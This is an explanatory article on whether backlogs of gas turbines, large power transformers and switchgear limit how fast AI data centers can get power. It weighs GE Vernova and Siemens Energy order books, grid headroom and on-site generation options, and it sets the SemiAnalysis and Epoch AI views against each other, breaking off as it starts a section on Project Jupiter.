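# Gas turbine and transformer backlogs as a limit on power for AI data centers

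## The argument and the equipment it concerns

Gas turbines generate electricity, large power transformers change its voltage, and switchgear routes it to large users. In the mid-2020s, makers of this equipment took on orders that would take them years to fill. GE Vernova, an American company and one of the three big gas turbine makers, had a turbine backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) in mid-2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Over the same years, technology companies began building data centers for artificial intelligence on a scale that strains the grid. One 300-megawatt (MW) campus uses about as much electricity in a year as 200,000 American households. Many analysts conclude that the equipment shortage limits how fast such sites can start up, and so how fast AI computing can grow.

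### From the gas plant to the chip

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air, burners heat the air by burning gas in it, and the hot gas spins a set of blades. The blades turn a shaft that drives a generator, which produces electricity. A generator step-up transformer then raises the voltage so that less energy is lost as heat in the grid's wires. Power is voltage times current, so raising the voltage reduces the current needed to carry the same power. The loss in a wire grows with the square of the current (I²R, where I is the current and R is the wire's resistance). Moving the same power at 33 kilovolts instead of 230 takes about seven times the current, and the same wire would lose about 49 times as much power.

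High voltage is dangerous near buildings, so it must be reduced in stages. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the usual route. A large campus takes its power from a line of 138 to 345 kilovolts. A large power transformer in the campus substation steps this down to medium voltage, 11 to 33 kilovolts. Medium-voltage switchgear, a metal enclosure containing circuit breakers, switches and meters, distributes the power to the buildings and cuts off any branch that develops a fault. A smaller transformer beside each data hall lowers the voltage to 415 volts. Low-voltage switchgear then passes the power to an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load for the minute or so that backup diesel generators need to start.

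Inside the racks, power supplies convert the alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and regulators next to the chip reduce it to less than one volt. In *Inside the 800VDC Revolution*, Bontigui, Ontiveros and Wang (2026) expected Google and Meta to begin supplying racks with 800-volt direct current instead in late 2026 or 2027. The early phases of that change leave the site's transformers and switchgear in place.

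All these machines are connected in series, so a site can use only as much power as the stage with the least capacity can carry. Ontiveros and colleagues give the example of a campus that needs 150 MW at its peak. It could run on two substation transformers of 80 megavolt-amperes each (a megavolt-ampere is roughly a megawatt), or the owner could buy a third as a spare. If only one of the two arrives, the campus can run at about half its capacity. If neither does, the finished halls have no power. The owner can't easily borrow a unit from elsewhere, because makers generally build high-voltage transformers to order, to suit the line that each will connect to. The small transformers beside the data halls, by contrast, come in standard sizes that many industries use.

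The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026) reports that the United States has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, the small kind near homes and businesses. Few people are affected when one of these fails, but a large power transformer serves many thousands of customers, and many of them can lose power at once if it fails.

A data center can also generate its own electricity on its side of the grid meter, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. This removes the wait for a transmission line, but the site still needs generating equipment, switchgear and the transformers beside its data halls.

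### Kinds of generating equipment

Gas turbines differ in size by a factor of a hundred. The biggest are heavy-duty turbines, which reach several hundred megawatts and have cores weighing 300 to 500 tons. According to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, only utilities and independent power producers had any reason to buy a turbine above 250 MW before ChatGPT. Most new heavy-duty turbines go into combined-cycle plants, where the turbine's exhaust boils water and the steam drives a second turbine. The second turbine makes the plant 50 to 80 percent more efficient than a gas turbine running alone, but the plant starts more slowly and takes longer to build.

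An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to generate power on the ground. Utilities keep these turbines for sudden peaks in demand because they can go from cold to full output in five to ten minutes. Industrial gas turbines are similar in size but are designed for stationary use, run at lower temperatures and start more slowly. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns petrol, and lose less efficiency than turbines at part load. Fuel cells generate current without combustion, by passing oxygen ions through a ceramic layer to combine with hydrogen from natural gas. Bloom Energy is the main supplier of fuel cells.

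The figures below come from Pandey and colleagues. Installation time starts when the machine reaches the site.

| Equipment | Output of one unit | Time to install | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty gas turbine | up to several hundred MW | 24 to 30 months, with testing | large power stations |
| Combined-cycle plant | up to 1 GW or more | about two years or longer | steady supply to the grid |
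| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 2 to 4 weeks | grid peaks, on-site plants |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5 to 50 MW | weeks | industry, on-site plants |
| Reciprocating engine | 3 to 20 MW | weeks for small truck-mounted units, up to 10 months for large ones | backup, grid peaks, on-site plants |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW, in groups | weeks | steady on-site supply |

The size of each generator affects how much backup a data center needs, as well as how quickly the equipment can be installed. A data center that depends on one large turbine needs a second in case the first stops, whereas a site with twenty small engines needs only a few extra.

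### Backlogs, reservations and gigawatts

A backlog is equipment that customers have ordered and makers have not yet delivered. For turbines, people usually count it in gigawatts and often add slot reservations, which are payments that hold a future place in a factory's schedule before the customer signs a firm order. In April 2025 GE Vernova (2025) reported 29 GW of gas equipment in its backlog and a further 21 GW of reservations "not yet in backlog". By October it was reporting a single combined figure of 62 GW. The like-for-like total therefore grew from 50 GW to 62 GW in six months, and comparing the 62 GW with the earlier 29 GW would wrongly suggest that it had doubled.

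Lead time is the wait from order to delivery, and excludes installation. At the end of 2024, Oglethorpe Power, which supplies power to electricity cooperatives in Georgia, reserved a slot for a combined-cycle plant. GE Vernova expected to book the order in 2025, and Oglethorpe expected the plant to run in 2029. Oglethorpe therefore expected to wait more than four years in total, and the lead time was only part of that.

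Once a plant is running, grid planners credit it with its firm capacity, the output they can count on when power is most needed, rather than its full rated output. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, counts nuclear plants at 95 percent of their rating, coal at 84, gas at 78, onshore wind at 34 and solar at 13. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, applied PJM's percentages to the whole country in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. It found that rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but firm capacity had stagnated and perhaps shrunk, because wind and solar had replaced coal. CSIS acknowledges that the adjustment is rough, since other grid operators use different percentages.

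Data center capacity in gigawatts is also ambiguous, because it can refer to either the IT load or the total load. The IT load (or "critical IT power") is what the chips, servers and network equipment can draw. The total load adds cooling, lighting and losses in the wiring. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) calculate both for a cluster of 20,480 Nvidia H100 chips. At 1,389 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network, the IT load is 28.4 MW. Equipment seldom runs at full power, so they take 80 percent of that, then multiply by 1.25 to account for cooling and the other additions. The average draw from the grid is therefore about 28 MW, which matches the IT load only because the two adjustments happen to cancel. At full power the same cluster would need 35.5 MW, and the transformers have to be big enough for that.

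A site that generates its own power needs an even wider margin. At a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT load, the supplier VoltaGrid is installing 2.3 GW of gas engines. According to Pandey and colleagues, cooling and similar needs raise power demand at the hottest times to 1.4 to 1.5 times the IT load, and spare engines add another 10 to 17 percent. A gigawatt of generating equipment at such a site therefore supports only about 0.6 GW of chips and servers, so it is a mistake to subtract turbine orders directly from forecasts of AI demand.

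### Where the argument came from

Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and the AI company xAI, gave the popular version of the argument at the Bosch Connected World conference in early 2024. New Atlas printed his remarks in *Elon Musk*. Musk said that chips had been in short supply a year earlier, and that the next shortage would be of step-down transformers, followed by electricity: "I think next year, you'll see they just can't find enough electricity". He blamed both electric cars and AI, and said the AI computing coming online was growing tenfold every six months.

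SemiAnalysis discussed Musk's remarks within weeks. Patel and colleagues judged him "mostly right" about the physical limits but badly wrong about the growth rate, which they put at 50 to 60 percent a quarter, or roughly 2.3 to 2.6 times in six months. They forecast that the world's data centers would need 96 GW of IT power by 2026, up from 49 GW in 2023, with AI using about 40 GW of that total. Pandey and colleagues later recalled that SemiAnalysis had expected AI demand in the United States to grow from about 3 GW in 2023 to over 28 GW by 2026. They called that prediction "very accurate" in December 2025, before the forecast's final year had begun.

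Patel and colleagues forecast demand by adding up the power that future chip shipments would require, but that total alone cannot show that supply would fall short. For supply, they relied on a separate count of more than 3,500 North American data centers, existing and under construction, and on that basis expected "a real power crunch".

Transformers were already scarce in June 2024, when the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, described lead times of 80 to 210 weeks for large units. The council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) lists data centers among the causes, along with the spread of electric equipment across the economy and the construction of wind and solar plants.

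The strongest wording is from CSIS, which in 2025 called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, meaning that only more electricity would speed up the whole. CSIS based this on evidence that developers care most about "speed-to-power", the time a site must wait for electricity. That wait had reached as much as seven years in Northern Virginia, and the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already owned. CSIS reasoned that building a gas plant can take as little as a year (Pandey and colleagues allow two for a large combined-cycle plant), but that a plant ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030 because turbine order books stretched past 2028. CSIS used SemiAnalysis's data for the number of data centers on the way, so the two are not independent sources on the size of the demand.

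CSIS was also writing about electricity in general. A site may lack power because the grid operator has not finished its engineering studies or because a state has not issued an air permit, and another turbine would not help in either case. The claim that equipment is the limit is narrower and requires more evidence.

### The three premises

Set out in full, it runs:

1. Makers of turbines, transformers and switchgear cannot deliver enough equipment for years.
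2. Data centers have no other way to get power soon enough.
3. Power therefore decides when AI computing comes online, ahead of chips, money or permits.

A long order book does not prove a shortage of deliveries. A factory with five years of orders can still ship everything data centers are able to install each year, especially if data centers outbid other buyers for early slots. The claim that manufacturers limit power for data centers would be false in that case, or if factories expanded fast enough to catch up, or if many reservations came from speculative projects that will never take delivery.

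The claim that data centers have no alternative would fail if enough of them could start on equipment that is easier to get, such as small turbines, engines, fuel cells or batteries, or if the existing grid could carry them. Firm capacity is the power available in the worst hours of the year, so a data center that cut its draw in those hours might connect without any new plant. CSIS cites xAI's data center in Memphis, which rented truck-mounted gas generators at a high running cost to avoid the wait for the grid, as proof of how much developers will pay for speed. The same example counts against the claim that there is no alternative, because xAI found power without waiting.

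A data center starts operating once it has power, a finished building, chips, permits and funding. Power determines the start date only if it arrives last. Chips kept in storage for lack of electricity would be evidence that power is the limit, while powered halls without chips, or turbines on a site with no permit to run them, would be evidence that something else is.

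## How long buyers wait for turbines, transformers and switchgear

GE Vernova's combined gas turbine backlog and slot reservations nearly doubled in a year, from 62 GW in September 2025 to 122 GW in September 2026, and GE Vernova (2026) expected them to reach at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Between July and September 2026, the company signed 11 GW of orders and reservations but shipped 5 GW of equipment, according to *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026). The Russian trade report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) puts the agreements signed in the first nine months of the year at 52 GW.

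The delivery dates on offer are also getting later. In July GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that contracts covered more than half of 2031 and that it was too early to talk about the timing of 2032. By October the company had sold several slots for 2032.

Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan are the other two big makers. Siemens Energy booked 15 GW of turbine orders from April to June 2026 and shipped 6 GW, leaving a backlog of 69 GW. Its executives spoke of lead times of three years or more, as Penrod (2026) reported in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. Mitsubishi's backlog is smaller. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives both 32 GW and 35 GW for it, up from 23 GW in 2025. Mitsubishi took ten orders for large turbines from April to June 2026,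 six from Japan and four from the United States.

### From a backlog to a waiting time

Dividing a backlog by annual output gives a rough estimate of the wait. GE Vernova shipped 5 GW in the third quarter, equivalent to 20 GW a year, the rate it had promised to reach by then. It plans to produce 24 GW in 2028.

| GE Vernova turbines counted | Amount | Yearly output | Years to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
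| Orders and reservations, June 2026 | 116 GW | 20 GW | 5.8 |
| Orders and reservations, June 2026 | 116 GW | 24 GW | 4.8 |
| Orders and reservations, September 2026 | 122 GW | 20 GW | 6.1 |
| Firm orders only, June 2026 | 53 GW | 20 GW | 2.7 |

These rows all use a constant annual output, but GE Vernova aims to make 30 GW in 2030. If it makes 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW in 2030, it will fill the 122 GW of orders around the middle of 2031. With no expansion, filling them would take until late 2032.

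Siemens Energy expects to deliver 15 to 16 GW of turbines in 2026. At that rate, its 69 GW backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, which is longer than the wait the company quotes. This is probably because some customers have ordered turbines for delivery well after the next free slot, so a new buyer can still get one before they do. Shipments also vary from quarter to quarter, and at the April to June pace the backlog would take less than three years to clear.

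The wait also depends on turbine size. Baker Hughes, an oilfield equipment company that also makes smaller turbines, sold ten 28 MW turbines to Twenty20 Energy for data center projects in Georgia and Texas. It planned to make the first deliveries in 2027, according to JPT's *Gas Turbine Order Furthers Baker Hughes' Attention on Data Centers*.

Installation adds 24 to 30 months for a heavy-duty turbine, so a buyer with a 2031 slot might have power in 2033. Companies can therefore quote either a five-year or a seven-year wait for the same turbine, depending on whether they count installation. Oglethorpe Power reserved its slot at the end of 2024 and expected a running plant in 2029, but a customer who approached GE Vernova eighteen months later could not expect even the turbine until 2031.

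Costs have risen as waits have lengthened. John Ketchum, the chief executive of NextEra Energy, which owns Florida's largest utility, said in early 2025 that a new gas plant would cost about $2,400 per kilowatt. NextEra had paid $785 per kilowatt for the one it finished in 2022. At those rates, the cost of a 1 GW plant rose from about $0.8 billion to $2.4 billion, and turbine prices have gone up since. Strazik expected the average price per kilowatt of GE Vernova's orders for the whole of 2026 to be about 50 percent higher than in 2025. He preferred the full-year comparison because part of the third-quarter increase came from a larger share of aeroderivatives.

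### Who holds the places in the queue

GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog in June was 116 GW, made up of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations (Turbomachinery International, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). Slot holders can still withdraw, and some never meant to build a plant but bought early slots to resell them. If many slot holders withdrew, later buyers would move up the queue.

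So far the evidence suggests otherwise. Customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders between April and June 2026, about a sixth of the amount still outstanding at the end of June. At that pace, the remaining reservations would become firm in a little over a year and a half. But these customers were near the front of the queue and had the most settled projects, so their orders are weaker evidence of what someone who paid a deposit in 2026 for a turbine in 2032 will do.

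Data centers are a minority of the buyers. GE Vernova has about 100 gas customers in 25 countries. Of these, 20 percent are buying for data centers, and most of the rest are utilities and similar traditional customers. The 20 percent is a share of customers, not gigawatts, so data centers' share of the turbines could be higher or lower. It also excludes turbines that utilities order because data centers are about to connect to their grids.

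SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that the world's data centers would add 47 GW of IT load in three years, or about 16 GW a year. If every new site ran on its own gas plant and, like the campus in Shackelford County, got 0.6 GW of IT load from each gigawatt of equipment, the sites would need roughly 26 GW of equipment a year. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together now deliver about 35 GW a year, enough for about 21 GW of new IT load if data centers got all of it.

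On these numbers, the two companies already build enough turbines for data centers, but not enough for all buyers. The first premise therefore holds for turbine buyers as a whole. Whether it holds for data centers depends on how fast they grow and how many places in the queue they can take from other customers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, said in August that much of the company's capacity had been going to data centers and to the United States, and that many other buyers had put off their decisions as a result. One would expect this if data centers were outbidding other buyers. But a technology company that decides to buy now can't outbid a utility that signed for its turbine in 2024, unless the utility agrees to sell.

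### Why the factories grow slowly

Turbine makers have twice been left with far more factory capacity than orders. American power companies rushed to order gas turbines at the end of the 1990s. Then Enron collapsed in late 2001, electricity prices fell, and developers cancelled orders for plants that were no longer needed. The second slump lasted longer. In November 2017 Siemens estimated world demand for large gas turbines at about 110 a year, while the industry could build about 400. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, and General Electric followed a month later with 12,000 in its power business.

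A maker that expands too far could repeat that experience in the 2030s, while one that expands too little loses some sales but earns more on each turbine. In GE Vernova's power business, the profit margin before interest, tax and depreciation rose eight percentage points in a year, to 21.4 percent. On a call in October 2025, the company's managers were asked whether turbine prices had peaked. They said they saw no decline and that reservations carried better prices and margins than orders already booked, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary of the call, *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

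The expansion plans are similarly cautious. GE Vernova had installed about 325 new machines in its turbine factories by mid-2026 and expected to have about 400 by December. Strazik has said much of the capacity for 30 GW a year will fit inside the existing plants. BNP Paribas analyst Moses Sutton told the trade publication Utility Dive that the company's decision to proceed with the plan will depend on firm orders.

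Siemens Energy has added capacity for about 30 medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans to add 15 more. Mitsubishi aims to double its capacity from the 2024 level, but its finance chief, Hiroshi Nishio, warned investors that this did not mean "immediately seeking to book twice as many orders as before".

Money alone would not shorten the wait for turbines much, because even a factory with new machine tools has to wait for blade castings from a handful of foundries. The blades nearest the burners work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, so they have narrow air channels inside for cooling. The foundry grows each of these blades as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because metal tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between crystals. Two American companies, Howmet and Precision Castparts, cast many of these blades and also supply the makers of jet engines.

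The same difficulty keeps most newcomers out. Mark Nelson, who runs the consultancy Radiant Energy Group, told Fortune that "only a few companies on Earth can make the highest efficiency turbines". Italy's Ansaldo Energia and South Korea's Doosan Enerbility are among the smaller makers of heavy-duty machines. In autumn 2026 ServerNews reported that Doosan had overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the United States. If so, American buyers are willing to accept a machine with a shorter track record to get an earlier place in the queue. A lead in new orders does not show how many turbines Doosan can build and ship.

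### Transformers and switchgear

Buyers of generator step-up transformers used to wait about 18 months. By the spring of 2025 the average wait was 144 weeks, or about 33 months, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and other large power transformers took 128 weeks. Wood Mackenzie expected the U.S. supply of power transformers to fall 30 percent short of demand that year, and the supply of distribution transformers to fall 10 percent short.

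These waits are long but shorter than the wait for a new slot at GE Vernova. A developer whose turbine arrives in 2031 can order the step-up transformer in 2028 without delaying the project, so the turbine usually determines when a new gas plant can start running. Transformer waits matter more to a data center that takes its power from the existing grid, because it needs no turbine and its substation transformer may be the last piece of equipment to arrive.

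Part of the delay comes from bushings, tap changers and core steel, which few companies make. A transformer that lacks any one of them can't leave the factory. A bushing is an insulated sleeve that carries a live conductor through the transformer's steel tank. A tap changer adjusts the voltage by switching between points on the winding. The core consists of thin sheets of a special electrical steel, which only Cleveland-Cliffs was producing in the United States in 2025.

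In October 2026 GE Vernova agreed to pay $9 billion for Trench Group, a German company that supplies it with bushings and also makes the instrument transformers that substations use to measure current and voltage (GE Vernova, 2026). Trench has about $5 billion in backlog and framework agreements, some of which run into the 2030s. Like a slot reservation for a turbine, a framework agreement lets a customer secure future supply before placing each order.

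Trench's yearly revenue is a little over €1 billion, so its $5 billion backlog is roughly four years of work at its present size. GE Vernova expects Trench's revenue to reach $1.9 billion in 2028, a rate at which the backlog would last less than three years. It also expects profit before interest, tax and depreciation to be about 36 percent of that revenue, which is a very high margin for a maker of industrial parts and a sign of how scarce the parts are. The purchase itself adds no capacity, but a new Trench factory in Charlotte, North Carolina, will add some when it starts making equipment for 765-kilovolt lines, which GE Vernova expects in late 2027.

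Transformer makers are expanding on a similar timetable. Siemens Energy plans to raise its transformer capacity by 50 percent by 2030. In 2025, Hitachi Energy announced a $457 million factory for large power transformers in Virginia, which it expected to open in 2028. In February 2026, GE Vernova paid $5.275 billion for the half it did not own of Prolec GE, a transformer maker with plants in the United States and Mexico. Prolec had committed about $300 million to enlarging those plants, and the spending was due to peak in 2026 and support sales in 2028.

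At the time of the deal, an analyst asked whether Prolec's capacity would limit its growth. GE Vernova's managers answered that Prolec had finished most of its expansion and had no obvious bottleneck. They were defending a large purchase to investors, and Prolec also makes smaller transformers, which are easier to make than the units in a campus substation. Still, their answer suggests that some transformer factories may be less far behind than the turbine factories.

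Data centers ordered more electrical equipment from GE Vernova between January and March 2026 than in all of 2025, as Storrow (2026) reported in *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before*. Orders passed $5 billion by June and $6 billion by September. GE Vernova, which sells both transformers and switchgear, reports these orders in dollars and turbine orders in gigawatts. The dollar totals therefore reflect higher prices as well as larger volumes, and they don't show how long a buyer of switchgear waits.

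New designs may eventually ease the backlog somewhat. A solid-state transformer changes the voltage with power electronics and can be much smaller than a conventional unit. A large cloud company has ordered a 6 MW model from GE Vernova, though a 150 MW campus would need 25 of them.

Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide about 80 percent of power transformers in the United States in 2025. China has the world's largest transformer industry and could supply more, but American utilities have reason to hesitate over Chinese units for high-voltage substations. In May 2020 President Trump signed an order restricting grid equipment from countries that the government considers adversaries. The Biden administration suspended it in January 2021, but a large transformer should last for decades, and a later president could restore the restrictions in that time.

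## Whether data centers can get power without joining the queue

Most data centers in the United States run on grid power. How many more the grid can supply depends on its headroom. In *US Grid Constraints*, written for SemiAnalysis, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) calculate each region's headroom by subtracting peak demand and the reserves that planners require from the firm capacity of its power plants. They expect headroom across the country to fall below zero by 2027.

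PJM's capacity auction for 2027–28 already fell about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target. It secured about 134.5 GW of firm capacity, which gives a reserve margin of 14.4 percent against a target of 20 percent. PJM will still have more capacity than its expected peak demand, but less reserve than it wants for heat waves and breakdowns. It could accept a smaller reserve at a higher risk of blackouts.

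Ontiveros and colleagues expect the whole country to add about 15 GW of firm capacity a year at first. They forecast that data centers will add 21 GW of demand in 2026. Other customers also need some of the new capacity.

The data company S&P Global is less pessimistic about supply. It finds about 70 GW of spare generating capacity even in the tightest hours. Data center requests by 2030 come to 85 GW, and serving them reliably would take about 100 GW, leaving the country 30 GW short. S&P Global also warns that the spare capacity is poorly matched to the regions where data centers are growing, so some of those regions could run short well before the country as a whole does.

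Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues instead that the country has enough electricity but cannot connect it to the people who want it. Before a power plant or a large customer connects, the grid operator simulates its effect at peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. Operators take requests in order of arrival and charge little for them, so developers file speculative ones, sometimes for the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of the projects behind it in the queue. The median wait to connect a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

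Many projects in PJM get through the queue and still don't get built. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, about 57 GW of projects there have finished their studies and hold connection agreements or offers of one. But since 2020, some 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas, have collapsed before operating, largely because of problems with permits, late equipment and financing. Permitting accounted for 29 percent of changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23 percent. Faster studies would help, but judging by these figures, permitting and equipment would still hold projects back, with equipment the smaller obstacle.

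### Building a plant on site

A developer who can't wait for the grid can generate power behind the meter. Pandey and colleagues gave these lead times and costs in December 2025. The costs include installation.

| Equipment | Lead time | Cost per kilowatt | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 18 to 36 months, 12 for some small units | $1,700–2,000 | burns more fuel per unit of power at part load |
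| Industrial gas turbine | 12 to 36 months | $1,500–1,800 | less efficient and slower to start |
| Reciprocating engine | 15 to 24 months | $1,700–2,000 | hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cell | weeks to install, once made | $3,000–4,000 | price, and stacks that wear out in 5 to 6 years |

The turbine figures are probably the most out of date. In September, another SemiAnalysis report, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026), described turbines as sold out until after 2030, although Baker Hughes had promised some small ones for 2027.

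Engines are easier to get than turbines. They run at 600 to 700°C, much cooler than a turbine, so most of their parts can be ordinary cast iron, steel and aluminum, and their makers don't depend on the few foundries that cast turbine blades. Utilities also buy few engines, so data centers face less competition for factory slots. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts, up from 12 a year earlier. Ontiveros and colleagues concluded that getting around the limits at GE Vernova and Siemens "proved far easier than many had feared".

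Bloom Energy, the main fuel cell supplier, aimed to reach a production capacity of 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. It holds 3.8 GW of the on-site AI orders that SemiAnalysis tracks, or nearly two years of output at that rate.

An off-grid site needs more generating equipment per megawatt of demand because it must have its own spares. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a site that needs 200 MW in total, including cooling. Seven 30 MW turbines running at 95 percent output supply that power. An eighth starts if one fails, and a ninth covers for one that is down for maintenance. The site therefore buys 270 MW of turbines, 35 percent more than it uses, and in a hot climate it may need ten or eleven turbines. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, nine turbines cost $459 million to $540 million, or about $2,300 to $2,700 per kilowatt of demand. If the site used 11 MW engines instead, it would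 need 26 of them, or 286 MW in all. A grid shares its spares across thousands of generators, so each site that goes off-grid adds to the total demand for equipment.

Some developers buy a place in the turbine queue from others, including speculators and developers whose projects have failed. The clearest public price that Holbrook and colleagues found was 16 percent above the factory price of the turbine, or 46 percent with all costs included, for delivery within about two years instead of five. At $1,000 per kilowatt, roughly what the data center developer Crusoe agreed to pay Boom Supersonic for its new turbines, a 46 percent premium adds $460 per kilowatt. Resale moves existing turbines toward the buyers who will pay most for speed, often data centers, without increasing the total supply.

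### Orders, and why buyers pay

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of them placed between April and June. They expected only about 3 GW of IT load to be running by the end of the year. The orders are measured in generator capacity, and at the Shackelford County ratio of 0.6 GW of IT load per GW of generators, they would support about 45 GW of IT load, fifteen times the amount expected to be running. Much of the gap is due to delivery times, since an engine ordered in spring 2026 should arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Until then, the orders are a better measure of demand than of how much developers can build.

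Data center developers want to avoid the queue because a late data center loses more money than an expensive power plant costs. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of IT load at about $5 billion. Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud company, which rents out chips, takes in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, revenue matches the cost of the plant in five to six months. Holbrook and colleagues instead use $100 billion a year, which would match the cost in 18 days. They give a figure of 20 days, which is the result if only a 90 percent gross margin is counted.

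The $100 billion figure describes what a gigawatt can earn for a company that sells access to its own AI models, so the gap between it and the $12 billion figure doesn't show growth in one business. The higher figure also can't be an average across all AI data centers. *AI energy use*, an overview from the AI research group Epoch AI, puts their total capacity at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, which at $100 billion per gigawatt would bring in $3 trillion a year. Both figures are revenue rather than profit, and that revenue has to pay for the chips as well as any power plant.

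The argument for on-site power still holds at the lower estimate, since even a plant at twice the price would cost no more than a year's revenue. But if demand collapsed and a gigawatt earned $1 billion a year, the plant alone would cost five years of revenue, and waiting for the grid would make more sense. SemiAnalysis sells its order counts and revenue models to investors, which gives it a commercial interest in a large and growing market, and outsiders can't check most of its project data.

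### Epoch AI's case that power is a weak bottleneck

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), four Epoch AI researchers argued that power would not slow American AI much. The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter that carries its writers' own views. They start from the common observation that American power supply has been flat for decades. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices were also flat for the last two decades of that period, and they should have risen if the country had wanted more power and been unable to build it. The researchers infer that supply stayed flat because there was little demand for more.

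They then assume that AI will need 100 GW by 2030, above their own range of 30 to 80 GW, and look for ways to meet that demand with gas, solar power and flexible demand. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028, and thought the energy system was not equipped for such growth. The two are fairly close on how much power AI will need but differ on how quickly the country can respond.

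Epoch AI adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy and gets more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. It acknowledges that the turbines are for customers worldwide and that planners count only about 80 percent of gas capacity as firm. The United States provides 20 to 40 percent of the big makers' revenue. If American buyers took 30 percent of the 200 GW, they would get 60 GW, or 48 GW firm, and data centers would have to share that with utilities that ordered first. Epoch AI argues that data centers can buy out other customers because AI chips cost about ten times as much as the power to run them. The resale market shows that some can, but nobody has yet tested this at tens of gigawatts.

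Solar panels are easy to get. At the 2024 pace of 40 GW a year, the United States would install 200 GW in five years, which one estimate reduces to 40 GW to allow for nights and clouds. PJM's 13 percent rating would reduce it to 26 GW. Ontiveros and colleagues add that each new solar farm is worth less to the grid than the last, because they all produce at the same hours, and that planners in some congested parts of Texas count new solar as almost nothing. Four-hour batteries also lose value as more are added, because once a grid has enough of them to cover brief shortages, the remaining risk is from long ones.

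A developer could run a campus off the grid on solar panels, batteries and a little gas. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about two years to build one, but each gigawatt of panels covers about 30 square kilometers. Batteries that can supply power for four hours cost about $1,300 per kilowatt, not including the panels, according to Works in Progress. The best working example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, which Crusoe and Redwood Materials run on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. It had power 99.2 percent of the time over seven months. At that rate, it would be without power for about 70 hours a year, compared with about 6 for the average American grid connection.

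Flexible demand offers the most capacity and needs the least equipment. Researchers at Duke University estimated that the grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly grid electricity at peak times, and 126 GW if they gave up 1 percent. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, cites the Duke work for a figure of roughly 100 GW without new plants or lines. Works in Progress says the 76 GW case would mean disconnecting for 22 hours a year, but Epoch AI explains that the cuts would usually be partial and spread over about 85 hours. A site could cover them with its backup generators or with batteries at the same $1,300 per kilowatt.

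The lead time for connecting a data center with flexible power use depends more on rules than on manufacturing. Since July 2026, Texas has let a data center connect its full load if the grid operator can reduce its power use in real time. PJM proposed making such cuts compulsory if too few sites volunteered, but technology companies and utilities objected. Some of Meta's AI data centers have no backup generators, so they would have to stop computing during a cut. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but they doubt it will spread soon.

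Epoch AI concludes that getting power will add months, but not years, to construction. Its turbine calculations look weaker now that manufacturers have sold most of their production slots through 2031. Its broader argument, that companies spending this much on chips will find a way to pay for power, looks stronger because developers have since ordered engines and fuel cells that Epoch did not count. SemiAnalysis is much more pessimistic about the grid but also expects data centers to get their power. Neither source supports the premise that data centers can get power only by joining the queue.

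### Project Jupiter

Oracle is developing Project Jupiter, a campus in Santa Teresa, New Mexico, for OpenAI, with 1.3 GW of IT load and no grid supply. The developers found turbines without joining the long queue for heavy-duty machines, but Holbrook and colleagues describe how months of delay can still add up.

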